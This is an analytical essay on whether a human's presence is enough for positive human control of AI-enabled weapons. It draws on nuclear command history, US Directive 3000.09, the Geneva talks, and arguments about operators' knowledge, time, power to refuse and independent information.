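# Positive human control of weapons: whether a human's presence is enough, and what real understanding would require

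## What positive human control means and how presence can fall short of it

Positive human control means that each use of a weapon requires a deliberate human act. Governments rely on this idea, in various wordings, when they promise that people will stay in charge of weapons that use artificial intelligence. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have made such a promise about nuclear weapons. How much the human must understand for the act to count as control is still disputed.

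In an invented example, two operators, Adler and Brandt, sit at identical consoles and press the same approval button. Each press releases one weapon at a target that software has proposed. Adler knows that the software tends to mistake farm machinery for armoured vehicles at dusk. She has ten minutes to compare drone video of the target with a separate report from a patrol, and her commander will accept a refusal. Brandt sees only a coordinate. He has twenty seconds to decide, and his superiors expect him to approve.

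The logs from Adler's and Brandt's consoles would look alike, each showing an authorised person, an approval and a release. In both cases, the weapon could not have been released unless the operator pressed the button. So if Adler has control and Brandt does not, the difference must lie in something the logs leave out.

### The vocabulary

Positive control, a term with a long history in nuclear forces, means that nobody can use a weapon without an affirmative order or act by an authorised human. If that human does nothing, the weapon is not used. This requirement does not specify what the human must know when giving the order or acting.

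The phrase "positive human control" has no agreed definition, and no treaty or statute appears to use that exact phrase. The nearest statutory wording is "positive human actions", which the United States Congress used in a 2024 law on presidential decisions to employ nuclear weapons. On its face, an "action" is a weak requirement, since Brandt's press is also an action.

Most of the public debate describes human control in terms of loops. An operator is in the loop if the system cannot attack without his approval, and on the loop if it can attack but he may stop it. If the operator faints, the attack still happens if he was on the loop, but not if he was in it. Strictly, then, only an operator in the loop exercises positive control over each attack, although someone must still have switched on the system that an operator on the loop supervises.

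The labels are less firm than they sound because they depend heavily on where one draws the loop. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card for British defence project teams, illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates the intercept. The pilot is in the loop if it is drawn around the launch, but not if it is drawn around the final approach.

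A weapon's hardware doesn't determine its operator's role. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack or abort. The drone could have operated without this approval, but procedure required it, which put the operator in the loop.

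The phrase "each use" is also ambiguous. The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original selection still allows the swarm to hunt the tanks down one by one. A human acted deliberately, but on information that is now out of date.

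Adler and Brandt both work with a decision-support system, software that proposes targets or assessments to a human who formally decides. Because such software always keeps a person in the loop, at least nominally, it is the hardest test for any standard that requires only a person's presence.

### Three standards that compete

Diplomats and campaigners have tried to say what more they want by adding an adjective.

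The standard of meaningful human control requires human control to be substantive, not only formal. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, first proposed the standard and wants a legal obligation to ensure such control and a ban on systems that lack it. Human Rights Watch (2016) interpreted the standard as covering how targets are selected and engaged, and insisted on control over individual attacks as well as whole operations.

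The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise that judgment, but it fixes no single point at which a human must act. The phrase has no formal definition. In 2016, American diplomats defended the vagueness as deliberate, saying that the right level depends on the setting.

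The draft that states discussed in 2025 at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Australia, Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and others supported the phrase. Austria and Belgium also supported it but would have preferred the word "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it, and Russia objected that the term was subjective and had no general relation to international law.

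None of this is settled law. In November 2026, the states in the Geneva talks gave themselves two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The American standard is also in some doubt. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), published in March, said that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently" removed the requirement of human judgment. Just Security treated the requirement as still standing in July. By then, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) had ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. An order to update the directive fits better with the view that it was still in force, but does not guarantee that the 2023 wording will survive.

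The word "control" matters as well as the word "positive". SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that the United States affirms human "control" over nuclear decisions but advocates human "judgement" over conventional force. A commander can exercise judgement once, hours ahead, when he decides where and when to send a weapon, whereas control suggests that he can still affect what happens afterwards.

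A supporter of meaningful human control would probably judge that Brandt falls short. Under the other two standards, whether he does reasonably depends on context. If he is defending a ship against incoming missiles, twenty seconds may be all that anyone could have. If he is approving strikes on houses, it is hard to see what would excuse the hurry. But identifying what he is missing requires a more detailed account than the adjectives in these standards provide.

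### What presence can lack

Michael Boardman and David McNeish, of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describe nominal human control in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper for NATO's science organisation. In their account, control is nominal when an organisation includes a human mainly to satisfy policy and that person has little or no agency. The person lacks the time, the understanding or the ability to affect what the system does in an informed way. They call the result an "illusion of human control".

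They also set out six dimensions of real control that an earlier NATO team developed: freedom of choice, ability to affect the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do. Each is a matter of degree, so an operator's control can fall at many points between Adler's and Brandt's. To judge whether presence is enough, it helps to regroup the six into knowledge, time and the power to refuse, and to add independent information, which the NATO list does not quite capture. An operator can lack any one of these four while having the rest, as taking them away from Adler one at a time shows.

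**Knowledge.** Suppose nobody has told Adler about the trouble at dusk. She still has her video, her ten minutes and her right to say no. But when a blurred shape appears in failing light and the software labels it a tank, she has no reason to look harder than she would at noon. She needs functional understanding, which means knowing what the system does, where it fails and what effects to expect, but not its inner workings. Similarly, a driver should know that brakes fade on a long descent but doesn't need to know the chemistry of the brake pads. Functional understanding also has to be specific, because a general warning that software makes mistakes would not have given Adler a reason to distrust this particular image.

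**Time.** One of the design requirements that Boardman and McNeish reproduce is that a trained person should have enough time to understand the situation, understand the state of the system, predict its behaviour, decide and act. Brandt's twenty seconds would give him four seconds for each of these five tasks. Extra evidence on his screen would do little to help, because he would have no time to look at it. Long watches at the console also matter, because attention fades over time even when no single decision is rushed.

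But more time is not always available. Boardman and McNeish accept that live supervision can be impossible or undesirable because an enemy may jam the link, a defensive system may have to react faster than a person can, or one operator may have too many machines to watch. In such cases, they look to control in advance, by limiting where, when and how a system may act. This is a serious objection to judging control only by the last few seconds, and the question becomes what the people who set the limits understood.

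**The power to refuse.** A button marked "reject" shows only that refusal is technically possible. An operator may know that a recommendation is wrong and still be unable to do anything useful about it. The rejection may take effect too late, or Brandt's superiors may ask him to justify every refusal but never an approval. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes how interfaces that hide uncertainty or restrict the override make an operator's intervention "more symbolic than substantive".

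**Independent information** is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets, 10 of which are wrong (the numbers are invented). Brandt sees only coordinates, so he cannot tell which ones are wrong. If he is cautious and refuses 20, on average he will refuse 2 wrong targets and 18 right ones. Of the 80 he approves, 8 will be wrong, which is the same one-in-ten error rate as before he looked.

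In general, if a share *e* of the software's proposals are wrong, and the operator is as likely to refuse a right proposal as a wrong one, the expected share of errors among the approved strikes is still *e*. His review reduces the number of strikes without making the remaining ones more accurate. To lower the error rate, he needs information that helps him tell right proposals from wrong ones. A confidence score from the software might help a little, but the program could apply a cut-off to that score without him. The patrol report gives Adler information that the software does not have.

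The NATO list comes close to this by requiring a sufficiently accurate understanding of the situation. But under the accompanying requirements, the AI system must provide the information for that understanding. An operator could apparently meet all six dimensions on paper even if everything on the screen came from one sensor and one model. If that model were wrong, the operator would have a clear and detailed but false picture of the situation.

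People who have independent information may not use it. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. Experiments can measure how strong this bias is among people who approve machine recommendations.

### Who takes the blame

Suppose both operators approve a strike on a tractor. Investigators will find a name and a time in each log, and they will naturally ask Brandt why he pressed the button. But he had no way to know better and wasn't really free to refuse. Nothing in his log will identify the people who gave him twenty seconds, chose what his screen would show and set the expectation that he would approve.

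Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a position like Brandt's, in work that Boardman and McNeish cite in their account of nominal control. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision, a person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a failure they had no control over. An organisation can put someone in this position without intending to, by having them sign off on the system's actions and then holding them responsible because they signed.

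Holding someone accountable for a weapon's use does not by itself show that he had control over it. A common argument for keeping a human in the loop is that someone must be accountable, and requiring human approval does make it easy to name a person. But whether that person deserves the blame depends on what he knew and could have done.

### Where the views part

There are three competing views of cases like Brandt's. The first is that a deliberate act by an authorised person is enough. On this view, Brandt controls the weapon, and his ignorance is a fault in his training or equipment. The second is that human judgement can be spread across design, command and use, so his twenty seconds may be acceptable if engineers tested the system well and a commander set sensible limits on its use. The third is that control requires understanding by the person who decides, and if that person is Brandt,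 nobody at the console controls the weapon.

They part on four questions:

- **Do the rules demand understanding, or only a human role?** If a role is enough in law, those who want more are asking for new law.
- **Do people who approve machine recommendations catch the errors?** If they seldom do, even with time and training, the case for relying on the operator weakens, and so does the case for treating an approval as a safeguard.
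- **Can an operator understand an opaque AI system well enough?** The demand for understanding would otherwise amount to a ban on such systems, which some of its supporters would welcome.
- **Can anyone specify that understanding and test for it?** Without a test, a government could declare Brandt "appropriately trained" and change nothing about his twenty seconds.

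## The view that a deliberate act by an authorised person is enough

Hardly anyone explicitly argues that Brandt's press of the button is all the control a weapon needs. Government pledges promise a human decision, but they don't claim that nothing more is required. The view follows from the way the United States built control over its nuclear forces. That system's record is worth taking seriously, because as far as is publicly known, nobody has ever set off a nuclear explosion by accident or without authority.

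Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and the White House, comes close to this view in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He wants AI throughout the network that warns of attack and carries orders, and he calls the slogan of keeping it out "profoundly wrong". But he says that "pressing the button" must stay with the President. He sets this limit on AI without claiming that the President's pressing the button is sufficient.

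### Bombers that turned back

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile. Time's *Fail Safe* recounts that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers, then began cutting its reaction time. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, SAC aimed to have a third of its aircraft waiting on the ground with weapons loaded and crews ready to take off.

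The US Air Force chief of staff complained, apparently in 1958, that ready aircraft were little use if nobody had the authority to launch them (*Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian). He also complained of poor early warning and slow decisions. His remedy was a scheme called "Fail Safe", under which bombers could take off with "positive assurance" that they would not go on to their targets unless someone specifically told them to.

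Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* describes the Fail Safe procedure. SAC sent an alert order to its bases, and the crews took off towards their targets. Each crew flew to a Fail Safe point, which changed with every mission, and had to turn back unless it had received a coded order to proceed by then. It also had to check any such order with its base.

From September to December 1958, in an operation called Head Start, the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air continuously from a base in Maine. The crews heard frequent radio messages that needed no answer, and a different version of the message would have committed them to combat. According to the National Security Archive, SAC called this system "Positive Control".

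Under this system, bombers went home unless they received an order to attack, so a crew whose radio failed turned back. Under a recall system, where bombers attack unless someone calls them back, the same crew would have flown on to its target.

The scheme also let generals launch the bombers on a doubtful warning and find out during the flight whether the attack was real. Time expected SAC to know the answer long before the crews reached their Fail Safe points. So the original form of positive control did allow for understanding, by the commanders though not by the crews. When missiles joined the bombers, they still needed an order to launch, but a ballistic missile cannot turn round, so nobody had hours after the launch to check the reasons for the order.

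### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the right person orders their use and never work otherwise, but these demands conflict. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that the chain of command must both get a genuine launch order to the crews and prevent a launch without one. Fail Safe leaned towards "never", because the bombers would have turned back if an enemy had jammed the coded order.

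Authentication codes protect against forged orders. The President carries a card with codes that identify him to the officers who will pass on his order. The order that reaches a launch crew contains another code, which the crew compares with one already in its safe to check that the order is genuine.

Permissive action links are locks that stop anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, date the locks' development to the 1980s, but President Kennedy had already ordered them for American weapons in NATO countries in June 1962. Many of those weapons sat on allied bases, guarded by a few American soldiers, and the locks meant that someone who seized a weapon still could not use it. The US Navy gave priority to its weapons always being usable and left such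 locks off its missile submarines for decades, because a submarine cut off from a destroyed headquarters would have had no way to get the code.

The two-person rule guards against insiders by forbidding anyone to carry out a critical step alone. Each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does it wrongly, so the rule requires some understanding, but only of the procedure. The Pentagon also screens people through its Personnel Reliability Program. Lin explains that someone can lose their certification to work with nuclear weapons because of financial trouble, drug use or a mental disorder.

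Former launch officers have described how these parts work together in an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles. When a coded message arrives, two officers decode it, open a safe with two locks and compare the message with the sealed code inside. If the codes match, they enter an unlock code and turn their keys at the same time, at switches too far apart for one person to turn both. A second launch centre normally has to do the same before the missiles leave. The message specifies which plan to carry out and when, but includes no evidence of an attack and no reasons for the order.

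This form of positive control has never required the person who turns the key to understand why. A defender of the view can argue that the officers' ignorance is useful. Two people in a bunker have no satellite data, so they would be guessing if they weighed each order on its merits. An enemy might also gamble that enough officers would refuse. On this argument, it is safer for one person to make the judgement and everyone else to carry it out reliably.

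### What the act secures

The first argument for relying on the act is that people can check it. An inspector can test a lock, count keys and confirm that a missile won't launch without two officers, but he can't inspect what the officers understood. This advantage mostly applies within a state's own forces. Lin thinks no state could verify limits on a rival's use of AI, because nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code that runs on it. A rival's promise that a human is somewhere in the chain is about as hard to confirm. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, finds that China and the United States disclose such different amounts about their command systems that it is hard to tell at which stages human control would apply.

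The best argument for this view is that requiring a deliberate act **prevents accidental use**. A software fault or a stray signal cannot launch anything if launching takes two people and a code. But these safeguards prevent only launches that nobody ordered. Let *u* be the yearly chance of such a launch, and *m* the yearly chance that a President orders one because of a false warning. While both are small, the chance of a mistaken launch is about *u* + *m*. Suppose, with invented figures, that each is 1 in 1,000, so the total is about 2 in 1,000. Codes and locks that make *u* a thousand times smaller reduce the total to just over 1 in 1,000. After that, better locks hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from false warnings.

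The act also **establishes who is responsible**, and nuclear command does this better than Brandt's console. The President, who was free to refuse, answers for the order, and the crew answers only for following the procedure. Nobody low in the chain takes the blame for someone else's judgement, although a President misled by a false warning could fairly say that others shared in the mistake.

Finally, the arrangement works under time pressure. A crew can compare two codes in moments, while deciding whether a country is under attack may take far longer than a missile's flight. If everyone in the chain had to be satisfied that an order was justified, no order would get through in time. But the crew saves time only because someone else has already made that judgment.

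### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile launch officer, asked his instructors how he could know that an order to launch was lawful and came from a sane President. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. It held that a launch officer did not need to know this.

Hering's question was natural for an officer, since military law requires him to obey lawful orders and refuse plainly unlawful ones. The codes could not help him, because they establish only that the order came from the President.

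The Air Force had a reasonable point about Hering himself, who could not have judged an attack from inside a bunker. But he could have accepted that and still asked who did check. Other people examine the plans beforehand, which is part of the answer. Su and colleagues report that the process, as the Pentagon describes it, includes approval of nuclear plans by the Secretary of Defense, consistency with international law and advice from senior officials. A launch officer might therefore assume that lawyers had reviewed the option in front of him.

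But they would have reviewed it without knowing the occasion. A strike that is lawful in reply to an attack may be unlawful if no attack has taken place. In 2017 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said that he would tell a President if an order was illegal and would look for lawful alternatives. That check depends on the President consulting his advisers, and American law gives none of them a veto. In India, by contrast, only a political council can authorise use, and a separate executive council advises it, as Su and colleagues describe.

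### The President's few minutes

The American design relies on the President to understand the situation. A land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine can take fifteen minutes or less. In that time officers must detect the launch, assess it and brief the President. If he orders a response from the missile silos, the crews must launch their missiles before the incoming warheads land. Analysts commonly estimate that he would have ten minutes or less to decide, and Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six.

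The shortage of time comes from launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles before an incoming strike can destroy them. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders may have days or weeks in other situations.

In those few minutes a President hears a summary of what other people and their computers have concluded, rather than studying the satellite data. Lin imagines a chain with no humans in it that runs from satellites and radars to a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. This "technically satisfies" the requirement for a human in the loop, he writes, but the leader has nothing to go on except what the system provides. The leader is in the same position as Brandt, with far more at stake.

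Such a leader would lack the kind of independent information that ended a false alarm in November 1979. Someone had loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, which then reported a Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI system responsible for combining all the warning data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because a realistic tape imitates what the sensors would report in a real attack. He may be overstating this. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack, and software with its own direct feed from those sensors might have found the same.

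It isn't clear how close any country is to Lin's imagined chain. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts of military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But the head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting large streams of data. Daryl Kimball quotes this testimony as a warning sign in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), but the quoted words don't show that AI is used in the systems that would tell a President about an attack.

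Shanahan worries more about the systems around nuclear command. Intelligence sensors, conventional weapons networks and language models that help to write assessments can all affect the information that reaches a President. The President may not know that AI had any part in it, and in that case cannot allow for the errors that such software tends to make.

AI might also improve on the advice Presidents get now. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues this by comparing an AI adviser with a rushed human briefing rather than an ideal one. Software could estimate the military effects and civilian deaths of several options in the minutes available, giving the President more information than he has today. Su and colleagues add that faster detection could leave leaders more time.

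They probably would not get to keep that time. Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said in Breaking Defense's *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore, STRATCOM chief says* (2026) that adversaries could use AI to support targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines". Such an adviser's reliability would also be hard to show. Su and colleagues note that there have been very few nuclear crises from which a system could learn, which also leaves few on which to test one.

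### Covering the information as well

Defenders of the view can reply that a pledge can cover more than the final act of launching a weapon. The American pledge of 2022 covers actions critical to "informing" the President's decision as well as those that execute it. McGuire recalls in ChinaTalk that defence officials found the idea of renouncing AI for nuclear decisions odd when he first suggested it in 2021. He thinks the pledge got into the 2022 review of nuclear policy almost because they had more pressing things to argue about.

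The wider promise matters because leaders give up little by making the narrow one. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand such decisions to anyone else. Leaders would probably keep the launch decision for themselves without a pledge, but they have less reason to keep software out of the warning and analysis that come before it.

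Requiring people at those earlier stages could do real good, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov distrusted a satellite warning in 1983. But an officer who signs off a machine's assessment may be as badly placed as Brandt. Su and colleagues find that no state has fully specified which actions count as critical to informing a decision, let alone what the people who perform them must know. Requiring deliberate acts from more people adds approvals but does not ensure that any of those people could spot a mistake.

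Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to give the promise more substance. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants "firebreaks" that would block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. One would keep AI for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. That would make an unordered launch less likely, but a President could still act on a false warning from the disconnected system. His proposal to keep AI out of target selection goes further, because it protects the options from which a President chooses. European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project to produce a full list of such safeguards.

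An article in War on the Rocks suggests that the five major nuclear powers jointly declare their commitment to "positive human control" over nuclear use. Another War on the Rocks article proposes a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch, because errors can spread through a system whether or not a human is in the loop. The limit would have to include launches that a President orders by mistake. Otherwise, a government could meet it with better locks alone. The probability would also be difficult to estimate because an accidental launch has never happened.

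Other proposals deal directly with what the President knows. Shanahan would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants studies now of how AI in neighbouring systems could influence nuclear decisions, because there may be no time to ask in a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* calls for a standard method of assessing such risks.

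According to Lin, a nuclear application of AI is less risky when the stakes are low, the commercial world does something similar, people have time to review the output, and they can compare it with a known truth. It is also less risky if the rest of the system can carry on without the AI and the damage can be limited if the AI fails. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets most of these conditions. Judging whether an attack has begun fails at least the first three, and people may not be able to check the AI's judgment against the truth until the warheads arrive.

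In September 2026 Kimball, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, added independent audits and regular reports by military officials on their use of AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) likewise looks to security agreements between states to turn the principle of human launch authority into working safeguards. Lin expects little from agreements that nobody can verify. His objection is stronger against limits on what a rival may build than against measures a state would want for its own sake, and every nuclear power has reason to guard against false alarms from its own warning system.

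Both men also discuss posture, meaning which forces a country keeps and when it plans to fire them. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silo-based missiles, but he observes that without them it would not need to launch on warning. A President could instead rely on submarines that a first strike would probably miss, and could wait to see whether the warning was true. Supporters of the silos reply that an enemy would have to use many warheads to destroy them, which helps to deter an attack.

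## The view that human judgement can be spread over design, command and use

In nuclear command, one person decides whether to attack and the crews carry out the order. The division is rarely so clear with conventional weapons. By the time Brandt presses his button, engineers have chosen what the software can recognise, testers have accepted its error rate and a commander has decided where the unit may use it. On the second view, all these people supply some of the human judgement behind the strike. Brandt's twenty seconds are only the last part of it, and they may be enough if the others did their work well. American policy is the main official form of this view.

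### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets the American standard of appropriate human judgment and applies it to commanders as well as operators. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. It permits such weapons and, as Breaking Defense reported when it was released, prohibits no particular weapon system.

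A Pentagon official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. That fits the definition only if switching the weapon on counts as being in the loop.

The directive sets duties at several stages rather than fixing a moment for human approval. Each military service must certify that it has trained its operators to exercise judgement. The training must also ensure that operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions. This is close to functional understanding, so American policy demands more than a person's presence at the console, but it does not specify how much anyone must know about a particular attack.

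Testing has to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also stay within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or get more input from the operator. Later software changes need new tests. The aim is to reduce failures to an acceptable level, and the directive explicitly rejects the lowest possible level, which a weapon could reach by never firing.

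The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and give clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The stated purpose is to let operators make informed decisions about targets, but none of these requirements concerns evidence about the target. Brandt's screen could show that the software is running normally and which buttons to press, yet show nothing about the target except a coordinate. Another clause calls for data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but Brandt need not be one of them.

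Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. In the first review, they check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The second requires that the training and the interface have worked in demonstrations. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

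Weapons exempt from the senior review include supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt. A weapon that finds and ranks targets counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control over selecting them, so Brandt's approval exempts his weapon from the senior review. It would still need testing, a legal review and trained operators. But software that proposes targets without being part of a weapon system falls outside the directive altogether. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps that leads to a strike, as a weapon system in its own right, which would require changing the definitions.

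Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the senior review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it.

### Why the policy speaks of judgment

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains why American diplomats prefer "judgment" to "control". They argue that the law of armed conflict already requires human judgement in telling soldiers from civilians, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. They also repeat their older argument that the right level of human involvement depends on the setting. A counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less live input than a drone circling over a city in search of a target. They worry that too much attention to technical control can obscure the duty of commanders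 and operators to answer for what a machine does.

The argument about settings is the most persuasive of these. It is a reason not to require approval at one fixed moment, but the word "control" can still be used, because a commander can also control a weapon by limiting where and when it operates.

At the Geneva talks in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Good faith is about honesty, and Brandt is honest, so whether he meets the standard would depend on how much "care" is required of someone who has twenty seconds and a coordinate.

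The Lieber Institute article interprets the directive as requiring that people can understand, intervene in and override a weapon's functions when necessary. The directive's text is less strict. It guarantees a chance to intervene only in weapons it classes as operator-supervised, although its principles for military AI also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended.

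### Whether the 2023 edition still stands

The 2023 edition was probably still in force in late November 2026. On 5 June the White House ordered an update by 3 September, but no new edition seems to have been publicly announced. The Pentagon could have revised the policy without publishing it.

Even if the old wording survives for now, it is less secure. CSIS points out that the order puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, with yearly reviews. The order calls for AI that respects the chain of command but never mentions human judgement. It also requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Domestic American policy therefore uses a form of "control", the word American diplomats reject in Geneva, though for a narrower purpose.

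A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expressing concern that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile approved a bill that would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the review process into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the bill would also require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Such records could give investigators some of the information missing from the logs of Adler's and Brandt's consoles.

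The House version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon. Congress was still negotiating a final text when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*, apparently in November.

### One weapon from requirement to termination

Suppose engineers put Adler's software into a drone that finds and attacks armoured vehicles without human approval. An operator can watch it and call it off while the radio link lasts. The table covers each stage of this hypothetical weapon's life.

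| Stage | What someone decides | What that person must understand |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | An official decides what the drone must be able to do | Where units will use it, and who else will be there |
| Training data | Engineers choose the images from which the software learns | Which civilian vehicles resemble tanks, and in what light |
| Testing | Testers choose the trials and the error rate they will accept | How the trials differ from the battlefield |
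| Legal review | Lawyers decide whether forces could use the drone lawfully, and within what limits | What the tests measured and what they left out |
| Rules of engagement | A senior commander decides which kinds of target the drone may attack | Whether the software can tell those targets from everything else |
| Mission planning | A local commander sets the area, the hour and the length of the flight | The software's known errors and the civilian traffic in the area |
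| Activation | The operator launches the drone or holds it back | Whether the plan's assumptions are still true |
| Supervision | The operator watches the flight and adjusts it | What normal behaviour looks like, and what a fault looks like |
| Termination | The operator calls off an attack or the whole flight | How quickly the drone obeys, and when it is too late |

The fullest case for treating these stages together is a three-part series in *International Law Studies*, an American military law journal, with one part each on designers, commanders and operators. The author's summary for Just Security describes human control as a set of judgements made throughout a weapon's life. Legal advisers should join at the design stage, because otherwise engineers effectively settle legal questions when they choose the training data. A model trained on unrepresentative images may systematically misidentify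 targets, however careful its user is.

This account gives commanders more weight than they usually get in public debate. By limiting the area, the time and the kinds of target, they may achieve more than an operator who intervenes at the last moment. They need to understand the risks of the particular weapon thoroughly, though they don't need to write code. The author concedes that they rarely know fully how it will perform, since no testing can cover everything an enemy might do.

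The last part of the series gives operators three functions: guiding the weapon, observing it and terminating its attacks. Operators have "in some ways" the least control of everyone involved. The author advises governments to use the earlier stages to make up for the operator's limits, and to specify who exercises judgement, where and when.

If the software has a chance *f* of mistaking a tractor for a tank, and the drone meets *r* tractors an hour on a flight of *t* hours, the chance of attacking a tractor on that flight is about *r* × *f* × *t*, as long as the result is small. Engineers influence *f* and the commander influences *r* and *t*, so the risk depends on both design and command.

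In an invented example, midday trials put *f* at 1 in 100. The commander expects one tractor every two hours and plans a one-hour flight, so he estimates the risk at 1 in 200. But he sends the drone at dusk, when *f* is 1 in 5, so the risk is about 1 in 10. The same dusk flight over moorland, where the drone would meet a tractor once every fifty hours, would have had a risk of 1 in 250, with the same software and nobody watching.

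### Wood's case for weapons that nobody supervises

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or override after launch. He accepts that weapons should be under meaningful human control but denies that this requires live oversight. His argument can be laid out in four premises:

1. A person can control what a machine does without supervising it. Someone who sets a thermostat controls the room's temperature, although the thermostat makes each adjustment.
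2. Armies already use weapons that they cannot steer after release, such as long-range artillery and fire-and-forget missiles, and these weapons are not inherently wrong.
3. The people who deploy an autonomous weapon can narrow what it might do. They can choose its range, warhead and sensors, confine it to an area and an hour, and set the features that a target must have.
4. Those people know the weapon's limits and act on them.

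Wood concludes that such a weapon extends the will of the people who deploy it, so they control it and are responsible for it. He assumes that they act in good faith, that the weapon does not keep learning in the field, and that machines are not agents. Under the last assumption, a weapon that attacks a tank carries out a process that people set up and does not "decide" anything.

His example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. A careful commander would keep it away from building sites and might use it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. These restrictions make the weapon much less likely to encounter a tractor, although it still cannot tell one from a tank.

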